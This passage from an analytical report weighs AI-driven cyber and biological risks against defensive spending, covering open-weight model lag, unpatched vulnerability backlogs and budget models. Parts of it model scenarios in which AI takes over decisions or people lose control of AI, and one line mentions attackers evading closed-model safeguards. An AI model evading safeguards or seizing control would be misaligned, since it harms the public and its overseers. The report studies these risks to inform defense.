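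The trend alone cannot show who benefits, because defenders use the same skills to find flaws. Who benefits depends largely on who gets a capable model first. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them and withdraw the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run a private copy, so its developer loses those controls permanently.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. The open models' safeguards did little to hinder AISI's tests.

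Open models can also be cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. An attacker who waits a few months may therefore get similar abilities for less than half the price, without paying to develop the original model. Figures for total spending on AI capabilities include what the first developer spent, but don't show how cheaply others can get similar abilities afterward.

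#### Why the delay may matter more than dollars

AISI calls the lag between the best closed models and similar, freely available ones a preparation time, during which defenders with access to the closed models can act. Whether the lag is long enough depends on how quickly people develop and install fixes.

Anthropic says that developers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. Organizations then have to install the patch. For flaws that attackers are known to exploit, the median time to do this was 32 days in the previous edition of Verizon's annual study of security breaches, according to Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch*. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that it has since risen to 43 days. A US health research official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* put the average in health care at 491 days, compared with 60 to 90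 days in other sectors.

The table adds two weeks for writing the patch to each of these times, then subtracts the total from the lag. It counts four months as 122 days and seven months as 213. A negative result means open models catch up before the organization is safe.

| Organization | Days to write and install a patch | Days to spare, 4-month lag | Days to spare, 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
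| Median in Verizon's study | 57 | 65 | 156 |
| Slower end of sectors outside health care | 104 | 18 | 109 |
| Average in health care | 505 | −383 | −292 |

This calculation favors defenders because it assumes that they find the flaw on the day the closed model appears and report it immediately. It also mixes medians with averages, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

Doubling the middle estimate of funding for defensive technology in 2026, from $215 million to $430 million, would halve the ratio of hyperscaler spending to defensive funding, from 3,400 to 1,700. None of the rows would change unless the extra money made one of the steps faster. But if the lag shrank from seven months to four, every organization would lose 91 days while the ratio stayed the same. In this respect, a policy that delayed the release of dangerous open-weight models by three months could protect more hospitals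 than a large grant that didn't change their patching schedules. The delay would also have drawbacks, because defenders use open models too, and can run them privately and adapt them to their own systems.

The lag between closed and open models doesn't always give defenders a head start. An attacker who evades the safeguards on a closed model doesn't have to wait for an open one, and a government may have capable models of its own. Few defenders get early access. Glasswing, for example, began with only about 50 partners.

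Open-weight models may also take longer to catch up after a large advance. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would bring an open-weight equivalent between August and November. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI planned to release as an open-weight model at the end of July, did better than GLM-5.2. But it fell well short of the leading American models in a joint British and American test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI had warned that its estimate of the lag did not predict whether open models would match the latest jump on the same schedule.

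### Repairs that wait for people

Anthropic also scans open-source software that other people maintain, and far fewer of the flaws found there have been fixed. By November 2, 2026, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, according to its public tracker (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94 percent of them real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects, in many cases without outside review. The maintainers had patched 629, or 12 percent of the reported flaws and less than 2 percent of the possible flaws.

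The backlog is growing. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives totals of 26,153 possible flaws and 421 patches from around the start of September. Over the next two months, the models found about 11,800 more possible flaws and maintainers patched 208, or one for every 57 added. At that pace, patching everything already reported would take about three and a half years. The pace may improve because patches lag behind reports, and Anthropic's count probably misses some patches that maintainers release quietly.

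Not everyone trusts these figures. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while its summary listed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier also doubts the data and criticizes Anthropic for withholding details. He was responding to the May results, when even fewer flaws had patches. If the critics are right about severity, the backlog is less dangerous than it looks, but someone still has to read each report before deciding that it is minor.

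Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, do much of that work. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic's policy is now to agree on a sustainable pace with maintainers before sending a project many reports, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Bad reports add to their workload. Garrity recounts that Mythos reported five flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and that the lead maintainer confirmed only one. Earlier in the year, he had closed curl's bug bounty after seven AI-generated reports in a week contained no real flaw, according to Patch Day Alert's *Daybreak shipped without a single number of its own*, which is a weaker source because it is anonymous.

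#### Paying for the missing labor

OpenAI's Patch the Planet program tries to relieve maintainers by paying for more of the work. Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits ask each project's maintainers what help they need. The engineers then check every finding before passing it on, and they develop and test patches. OpenAI considers this human review essential because its models still produce many false alarms. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the program had identified 1,885 issues in 65 projects and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers accepted 458.

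Maintainers thus accepted patches for 24 percent of the issues, a much larger share than in Anthropic's scan. Part of the difference is because OpenAI counts patches that maintainers have accepted, while Anthropic counts only fixes that maintainers have released. OpenAI also works with projects that agreed to take part. Supplying a tested patch probably helps too.

| Program | Flaws found | Flaws repaired | Cost |
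|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge final | 54 planted and 18 real | 43 planted and 11 real | About $6,600 in computing per repaired flaw |
| DARPA's follow-up prizes | 83 | No total | $10,000 in prizes per flaw found |
| Glasswing partners, May 2026 | Over 10,000 serious | No total | At most $10,000 in credits per flaw found |
| Anthropic's open-source scan | 37,966 possible | 629 | Not published |
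| Patch the Planet | 1,885 | 458 patches accepted | At most about $37,000 per accepted patch |

The last figure divides OpenAI's entire $17 million commitment by the number of accepted patches. It is an upper limit on the cost per patch, because some of the money will pay for later work and general support of maintainers. Still, it suggests that money can buy some of the missing skilled labor. For open-source software, it is therefore too simple to say that a shortage of people limits defense more than a shortage of money does. Donors can pay reviewers and fund maintainers to work full time, but they cannot quickly produce someone who knows a twenty-year-old program well.

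#### Patches that nobody installs

A patch protects only the organizations that install it. Verizon found that organizations had fully repaired only 26 percent of critical flaws, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). Attackers got in through software flaws in 31 percent of the cases Verizon studied and through stolen passwords in 13 percent, the first time in the study's 19 years that flaws had overtaken passwords.

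This happened before the strongest models existed, since Verizon's data run from November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Verizon's researchers attribute the change more to slow patching than to attackers' use of AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, though newer models will probably make it worse.

The number of patches to install is rising. Epoch AI counts serious flaws published by 21 major software organizations, and the total for June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Some of the increase may reflect greater interest in looking for flaws, but an IT department that was already behind still has more patches to test and install. More spending on finding flaws could leave such an organization worse off for a while if published fixes show attackers where to look before the organization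 installs them.

#### Staff who can spend the money

Funders also face limits. Coefficient Giving titled its recruiting post *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. A job advertisement is weak evidence of a shortage, but the claim is believable because Coefficient has about $1 billion in AI grants to manage this year. Each large grant needs someone who can judge the work and a capable group to receive it.

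DARPA awarded $830,000 of the $1.4 million it had set aside for finding flaws in real software. This was partly because the rules capped each team's earnings at $10,000 per project and $200,000 in all. Still, seven expert teams had months to claim the remaining $570,000. Better evidence would come from comparing the number of strong proposals that funders rejected for lack of money with the number that waited because nobody had time to assess them.

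### Hospitals, utilities and other poorly funded defenders

The opposing case is that staff shortages are often caused by a lack of money. A hospital with more money could hire another engineer or replace a machine that no longer gets updates. Zaremba expects less wealthy institutions to find it much harder to deploy AI-based defenses as quickly as they need to. The 491-day average in health care is consistent with this.

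Searching for flaws with a commercial model can also be expensive. A research director at Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a model without realizing it and find only unimportant bugs. The systems from DARPA's competition are free to download but cost money to run. Zhang and colleagues note that these systems ran on large rented clusters, whereas small teams need something cheap that works on one machine.

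Yet operators of critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt tools even when they are free or cheap. Theori, which came third in DARPA's competition, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators. Its researcher Tyler Nighswander said that some operators didn't understand how the tools would work in their systems and others thought their own staff were enough. He said others wanted the help but couldn't get permission, and he called red tape the biggest limitation so far. Many operators also run customized equipment on which patches are hard to test and sometimes impossible to install.

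Government involvement may help. Trail of Bits worked with the US health department to search for flaws in medical devices, and has fixed many of them with hospitals and their suppliers. This was the biggest success Cybersecurity Dive found among attempts to reach infrastructure operators.

OpenAI's $1 billion Daybreak offer could show how much a lack of money limits defenders. If small utilities and local governments use up the credits and repair the flaws they find, cost was probably holding them back. If the credits go unused, that would suggest the obstacle is staffing, permission or trust. If defenders find flaws but don't repair them, that would suggest the obstacle is the shortage of people who can do the repairs. OpenAI would have to publish more than the number of registrations for outsiders to distinguish these outcomes.

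### Why biological defense is different

A software patch costs almost nothing to copy, but protection against a pathogen has to be manufactured, delivered and sometimes worn. Zaremba prioritizes protection that works against many pathogens, including protective equipment and clean indoor air. A better AI model may help design an air filter, but people would still have to install filters in every classroom.

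In March 2020, American health officials estimated that a full-blown pandemic could require 3.5 billion N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter airborne particles, in a year. The national stockpile held about 1 percent of that. Buying all 3.5 billion in bulk before a crisis, at an assumed price of $1 each, would cost $3.5 billion, more than Congress gave the three main biodefense programs together in 2024. If the masks keep for five years, replacing them would cost about $700 million a year.

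Buying respirators after an outbreak begins takes too long. Early in 2020, 3M doubled its worldwide output to nearly 100 million a month by using spare capacity it had kept for emergencies, but it expected the next doubling to take about a year. At 100 million a month, 3M alone would have needed 35 months to make 3.5 billion.

Vaccines have a similar delay. Scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days, and the first volunteer received a dose in mid-March, but British and American regulators did not authorize any Covid vaccine until December. A model that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved a few days out of about eleven months. Trials, manufacturing and review took up most of the rest. Congress initially directed almost $10 billion to Operation Warp Speed, the American program that paid companies to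 build up production while trials were still running, and the program later spent more.

Better models might shorten some of the later steps, for instance by choosing vaccine candidates that are less likely to fail in trials. The British AI Biosecurity Lab aims for gains of this kind. But building a second mask factory or completing a vaccine trial takes longer than the 4 to 7 months that AISI estimates for the lag. That estimate covers only cyber tasks, so the lag for biology could be longer or shorter. If it were similar, the factories and stockpiles would have to be in place before the dangerous model existed.

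A shortage of money limits biological defense more directly than it limits software repair. A government that orders a billion masks well in advance will get them, and each mask can protect someone even if the rest of the program goes badly. This doesn't hold for protection that institutions don't believe in, such as air filters when health authorities deny that a disease is airborne.

Whether AI spending helps biological attackers more than defenders is harder to judge. Zaremba warns that AI could lower the barrier to designing harmful pathogens. But an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which a model doesn't readily supply, just as it doesn't supply the masks defenders need. The argument that attackers gain more depends on defense being slow, as it was during Covid, and on a guess about how much models help attackers.

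### Which assumption holds where

Even within computer security, the two assumptions hold better for some defenders than for others, because a company that repairs its own code is much better able to protect itself than a hospital waiting for a supplier to fix its software.

| Defenders | Does capability spending help attackers more? | Does money limit defense? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
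| Companies that repair their own software | Probably not | Mostly no | Good on flaws found and fixed; little on attacks prevented |
| Open-source maintainers | Unclear while reports outpace repairs | Partly, since it can pay for reviewers and patches | Moderate, mostly from the AI companies' own counts |
| Hospitals and small utilities | Plausibly, because open models may arrive before patches | Partly, alongside permission and old equipment | Moderate on delays; weak on their causes |
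| People exposed to a pandemic | Plausible but unmeasured | Largely yes, if the money comes early | Good on lead times; weak on attackers' gains |

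## Setting a defense budget by need instead of by ratio

A funder who accepts that a lack of money limits some defenders still has to decide how much is enough, and a ratio doesn't help with that. Spending about $2.1 billion a year on defensive technology would cut the ratio of hyperscaler spending to defensive spending from 3,400 to 340, but there is no particular reason to aim for 340 instead of 34. Some people have tried to set a budget more directly, by reserving a fixed share of research spending for safety, estimating the value of reducing risk, or adding up the costs of particular projects.

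### A fixed share of research budgets

In 2024 the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with more than twenty other researchers, called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In the same *Science* article, *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, they estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety (cited in Growiec and Prettner, 2026, *The Economics of p(doom)*).

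The sum depends on which budget one divides by three:

| Base in 2026 | Size | One-third |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research computing | $14–19 billion | $4.8–6.4 billion |
| Research computing at OpenAI and Anthropic | $40–53 billion | $13–18 billion |
| AI share of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure | $550 billion | $183 billion |

The last row goes beyond the proposal's wording, because data centers that serve customers are not research. Even the smallest sum is more than twice what the 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give to AI safety this year.

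The amount a lab needs to spend on safety to reach a one-third share also depends on whether it moves existing money or adds new money. A lab that spends $30 billion on capability research and nothing on safety could move $10 billion to safety. If it kept all $30 billion for capabilities, it would have to add $15 billion, bringing the total to $45 billion.

No lab reports spending a third on safety. Anthropic has published an estimate that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety in a single week of 2026, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). The estimate rests on best-effort labels, and the week may not be typical. If it is typical, Anthropic will use roughly $1 billion of computing for safety this year and would need five or six times as much to reach a third.

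In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The pledge sounded closer to the proposal than it was, because the amount was fixed. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, that amount would be less than 1 percent of the total three years later. A pledge like this needs to be a share of a total that grows with the lab.

A fixed share is hard to enforce. Gan notes that outsiders can detect and count computing power but would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and some safety research does advance capabilities. A fixed share also doesn't depend on how large the danger is or how much good the money can do, so it would still be a third if the risk turned out to be ten times smaller.

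### What a smaller risk is worth

The economist Charles Jones starts from the danger instead. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the method that governments use for road safety and pollution:

1. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million.
2. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade or two. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That exceeds a year of American GDP per person, about $85,000.
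3. Spread over 10 to 20 years, this comes to 5 to 10 percent of income a year.
4. The result then needs adjusting for how well the spending works.

Jones compares this with Covid, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response, mostly by staying at home.

The fourth step needs a formula. If people spend a share s of GDP on reducing the risk, Jones's rough version is

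s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum. With a risk of 1 percent and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

His full model gives much larger answers, even though it counts only people alive today. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1 percent risk, and spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best plan is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, about $4.6 trillion a year in the United States. Jones also ran the model with thousands of random combinations of assumptions. The best spending level averaged more than 8 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in most cases. One percent is roughly $290 billion a year,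 more than 150 times the bulletin's expected total for AI safety.

#### The guess about effectiveness

Nobody has measured how much each dollar of spending reduces AI risk, and the result of Jones's equation depends heavily on what is guessed for that effect. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, observes that the costs of fighting Covid were well defined, but it is less clear what an investment against AI risk would consist of. The last two rows below are results reported in *preventing the terminator scenario*, from the newsletter klementoninvesting, and the two rows for halved effectiveness come from solving the equation again.

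| Change to the baseline | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Spending is half as effective | about 11% |
| The risk is half as large | 8.3% |
| Both | 0% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Future generations count too | 29.5% |

Halving the effectiveness of defensive spending cuts the calculated budget by less than a third when the risk is 1 percent. When the risk is 0.5 percent, it cuts the budget to zero, because even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety.

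A more basic problem with the baseline is that spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $134,000 but remove at most half a percentage point of risk, which is worth $50,000 at $10 million per life. In the March 2025 version, Jones appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption but to count ten years of spending as one. If costs and benefits both cover the full decade, the equation gives optimal spending of zero at the baseline, and a year's GDP would have to remove about 80 percent of the removable risk, instead of half, before any spending was worthwhile.

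The same correction lowers the rough formula's 1.8 percent to 0.18 percent, or about $52 billion a year, which is still 28 times the bulletin's total. The two versions give different results because the first dollars are enormously effective in the rough formula but only somewhat more effective than later ones in the full model. So little money goes to the problem now that the effectiveness of the first dollars matters most, and there is no data on it.

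A break-even test avoids some of this guesswork. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Spending $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by about 1 in 3.4 million. Spending 1 percent of GDP for one year has to lower that chance by about 1 in 12,000. A funder can't measure either change, but can ask whether a proposed program could plausibly achieve it. Under this test, a few billion dollars more is much easier to justify than several percent of GDP.

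The size of the risk is uncertain too. Jones cites a survey in which the typical AI researcher put it at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Lashkari warns that such answers can reflect overconfidence or the question's wording, and adds that people in Jones's model choose a budget only once, while in practice they would learn about the danger as AI develops. For comparison, Lashkari puts American spending on climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 percent.

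Jones told Gilson (2026) that he can't say exactly what the right number is. *Longtermism's Limited Role*, by Shulman and Thornley, supports his general approach. It argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more government spending against catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future. That conclusion holds despite the problems with the 15.8 percent figure, provided that some programs are good enough to pass the break-even test.

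### How much risk is tolerable

Growiec and Prettner ask how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for the wealth that advanced AI could bring. They imagine a benevolent planner with two options. If people keep control of economic decisions, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. If AI takes over those decisions, consumption grows by 30 percent a year when the AI shares human goals, and everyone dies immediately when it doesn't. The planner should hand over control only if the chance of extinction is below

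1 − W₀ / W₁,

where W₀ is total welfare in the slow future and W₁ is total welfare in the fast, safe one. In their baseline this comes to 0.28 percent. (One passage gives 0.0028 percent, apparently because the fraction 0.0028 acquired a percent sign.) Put differently, the slow future already provides 99.72 percent of the welfare of the fast one, so there is very little to gain by gambling.

That surprising figure comes from an assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, θ. When θ is above 1, well-being can't exceed a fixed limit, however much wealth grows.

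| θ | Largest tolerable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (baseline) | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

The AI economy's growth rate matters far less. With θ at 1.5, raising it from 5 to 40 percent moves the threshold only from 0.11 to 0.30 percent. Most studies of individuals put θ above 1, but Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that humanity's attitude to extinction may not match a typical person's attitude to financial risk. The baseline also discounts future welfare by 3 percent a year and ignores any diseases that AI might cure. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI lowers death rates.

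The 0.28 percent threshold can be used to decide whether to build such an AI, but not to set a budget. For that, Growiec and Prettner calculate what people would pay if development could not be stopped. With θ at 1, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds because consumption in that future grows by 30 percent a year, so people left with an eighth of it would be back at their starting level in about seven years.

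The payment is also for complete safety, which nobody is offering. Growiec and Prettner call the present underinvestment in AI safety "colossal", but they calculated the value of solving the problem. Setting a budget also requires knowing how much a given amount of money would help solve it. Their figures are of little use for defensive technology in particular, because they leave out deliberate misuse. Jones includes misuse, and one of his examples is an AI-designed virus.

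### Which computers to use for safety research

A lab that decides to do more safety research has to take the computing power from something else. Gan's paper compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research.

Gan's scenario covers the 18 months in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming top experts. At the start, the lab uses 50 percent of its computing for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. If nothing changes, there is a 75 percent chance that people lose control of AI. He takes that figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present it as an estimate.

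If the computing comes from customers, they lose services immediately, but new capabilities arrive on schedule. If it comes from capability research, each new level of capability arrives later, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare but also leaves the world exposed to each level for longer. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the computers that will be freed when capability research is finished.

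Gan's condition is that capability research should pay for extra safety research when

risk reduction from research funding / services lost > risk reduction from customer funding / services lost.

He evaluates it at the point where the lab already gives safety as much computing as it can divert from customers without exceeding a set limit on lost services. The units below are abstract, so only the comparison between rows matters.

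| Source of the computing | Risk reduction | Services lost | Reduction per unit of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3.29 | 39.3 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use the released computers at once | 4.10 | 66.1 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can't | 4.10 | 37.1 | 0.111 |

Slowing capability research reduces the risk by 25 percent more, but the delay is expensive if customers are waiting for the computers used for it. Customers are the cheaper source of computing if they would receive more than 63.5 percent of it once research is finished, and capability research is cheaper if they would receive less.

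The answer also depends on how the lab divides its computing now. If capability research uses more than 64 percent, the lab should take computing for extra safety work from that research in either case, because losing a little would cause very little delay. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that Anthropic should fund extra safety work by slowing capability research. That is probably right, but the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so capability research's share could be below 64 percent.

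In Gan's scenario, if customers give up 11.5 percent of their services over the 18 months, the lab can raise safety's share of all computing from a constant 5 percent to a constant 14.8 percent, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. If the same sacrifice is concentrated at the beginning instead of spread evenly, the chance falls to 51 percent, because early discoveries protect against everything that comes later. The best such plan starts with more than a third of all computing in safety and returns to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability.

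Gan also guesses at effectiveness, setting it so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. But his funding condition is less sensitive to the guess than Jones's budget is. If safety research were only a quarter as productive as he assumes, the cheaper source would stay the same in both of the table's comparisons. At a tenth, customers would become the cheaper source in both.

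### Pricing a list of programs

For defensive technology, a funder can list the projects, find a price for each and add them up. The figures in earlier sections are enough for a small portfolio:

| Program | Basis of the price | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile of 3.5 billion N95 respirators | $1 each, replaced every five years | $700 million |
| Patches for open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported | 4,458 unpatched flaws at up to $37,000 each | $165 million |
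| A second lab like Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million over three years | $45 million |
| Another competition like DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge | $29.5 million in prizes over two years | $15 million |
| Sum | | $925 million |

This is more than four times the middle estimate of funding for defensive technology in 2026, $215 million. Funding everything on the list on top of current funding would lower the ratio of hyperscaler spending to defensive technology funding from 3,400 to about 640. The respirators account for three-quarters of the cost. The other three programs together would cost $225 million, so funding only those would roughly double current funding.

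The prices are rough. The $37,000 per patch is an upper limit from OpenAI's Patch the Planet program. Each repair in DARPA's final cost $6,600 in computing. At that price, the backlog would cost only $29 million, but that leaves out the people who check the patches. Skilled reviewers are scarce, so a program that tried to clear the whole backlog in a year might have to pay them more.

A list also leaves out anything nobody has priced. Buterin and Zaremba both make clean indoor air a priority, but neither gives a cost. American public schools have about 50 million pupils, or about 2 million classrooms assuming 25 pupils in each. If a portable air cleaner and its filters cost $250 a year per room, the total would be $500 million a year, more than half as much as everything in the table.

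Official plans are larger because they include vaccines, drugs and tests. In September 2021 the White House published a pandemic preparedness plan priced at $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, or $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year. Earlier that year the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private panel of former American officials, proposed spending $10 billion a year for a decade. Both plans predate the current AI boom and cover natural outbreaks, so they are best compared with the $2.82 billion that Congress gave the three main biodefense programs in 2024. Either plan would cost roughly two to three and a half times that much a year. The sponsors of both plans wanted the funding, which is a reason to check the price of each item.

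Jones's value of $10 million per life can help show whether a program is worth its price. By that measure, a respirator stockpile costing $700 million a year is worth buying if it saves an average of 70 lives a year. That could mean 7,000 lives in one pandemic per century, about half a percent of the 1.3 million Americans who died of Covid. Even someone who doubts that people would wear the masks properly might accept that the stockpile would save that many. There is no similar calculation for the patches, because nobody knows how much harm the average unpatched flaw would cause.

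### Comparing the answers

| Method | Yearly budget | What it pays for | What it needs that a ratio does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of research computing at two labs | $13–18 billion | AI safety | A definition of safety research that auditors can apply |
| At least 1 percent of American GDP, from Jones's model | about $290 billion | Anything that lowers the chance that AI kills everyone | The value of a life, the size of the risk and the effect of spending |
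| The small program list | $0.9 billion in the first year | Defensive technology | Quantities, prices and evidence that each program works |

The largest budget is more than 300 times the smallest, but the methods disagree less than this suggests. The program list gives a minimum, since it includes only four projects and the total would grow as people priced more. Jones's 1 percent depends on his assumption about how well spending works, and correcting the time units would lower it. The one-third proposal falls between them largely by chance, because it is not based on costs or risks.

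The list is the most useful starting point for a charity or government deciding on next year's grants for defensive technology. It shows what the money would buy, and the funder can test each item separately and drop the ones that fail. It works less well for safety research inside labs, where nobody can say in advance what a solution will contain or cost. A share of the research budget makes more sense there, preferably a high share early on. None of these budgets can follow the rule for a single company's security spending, because that rule counts only the company's own losses.
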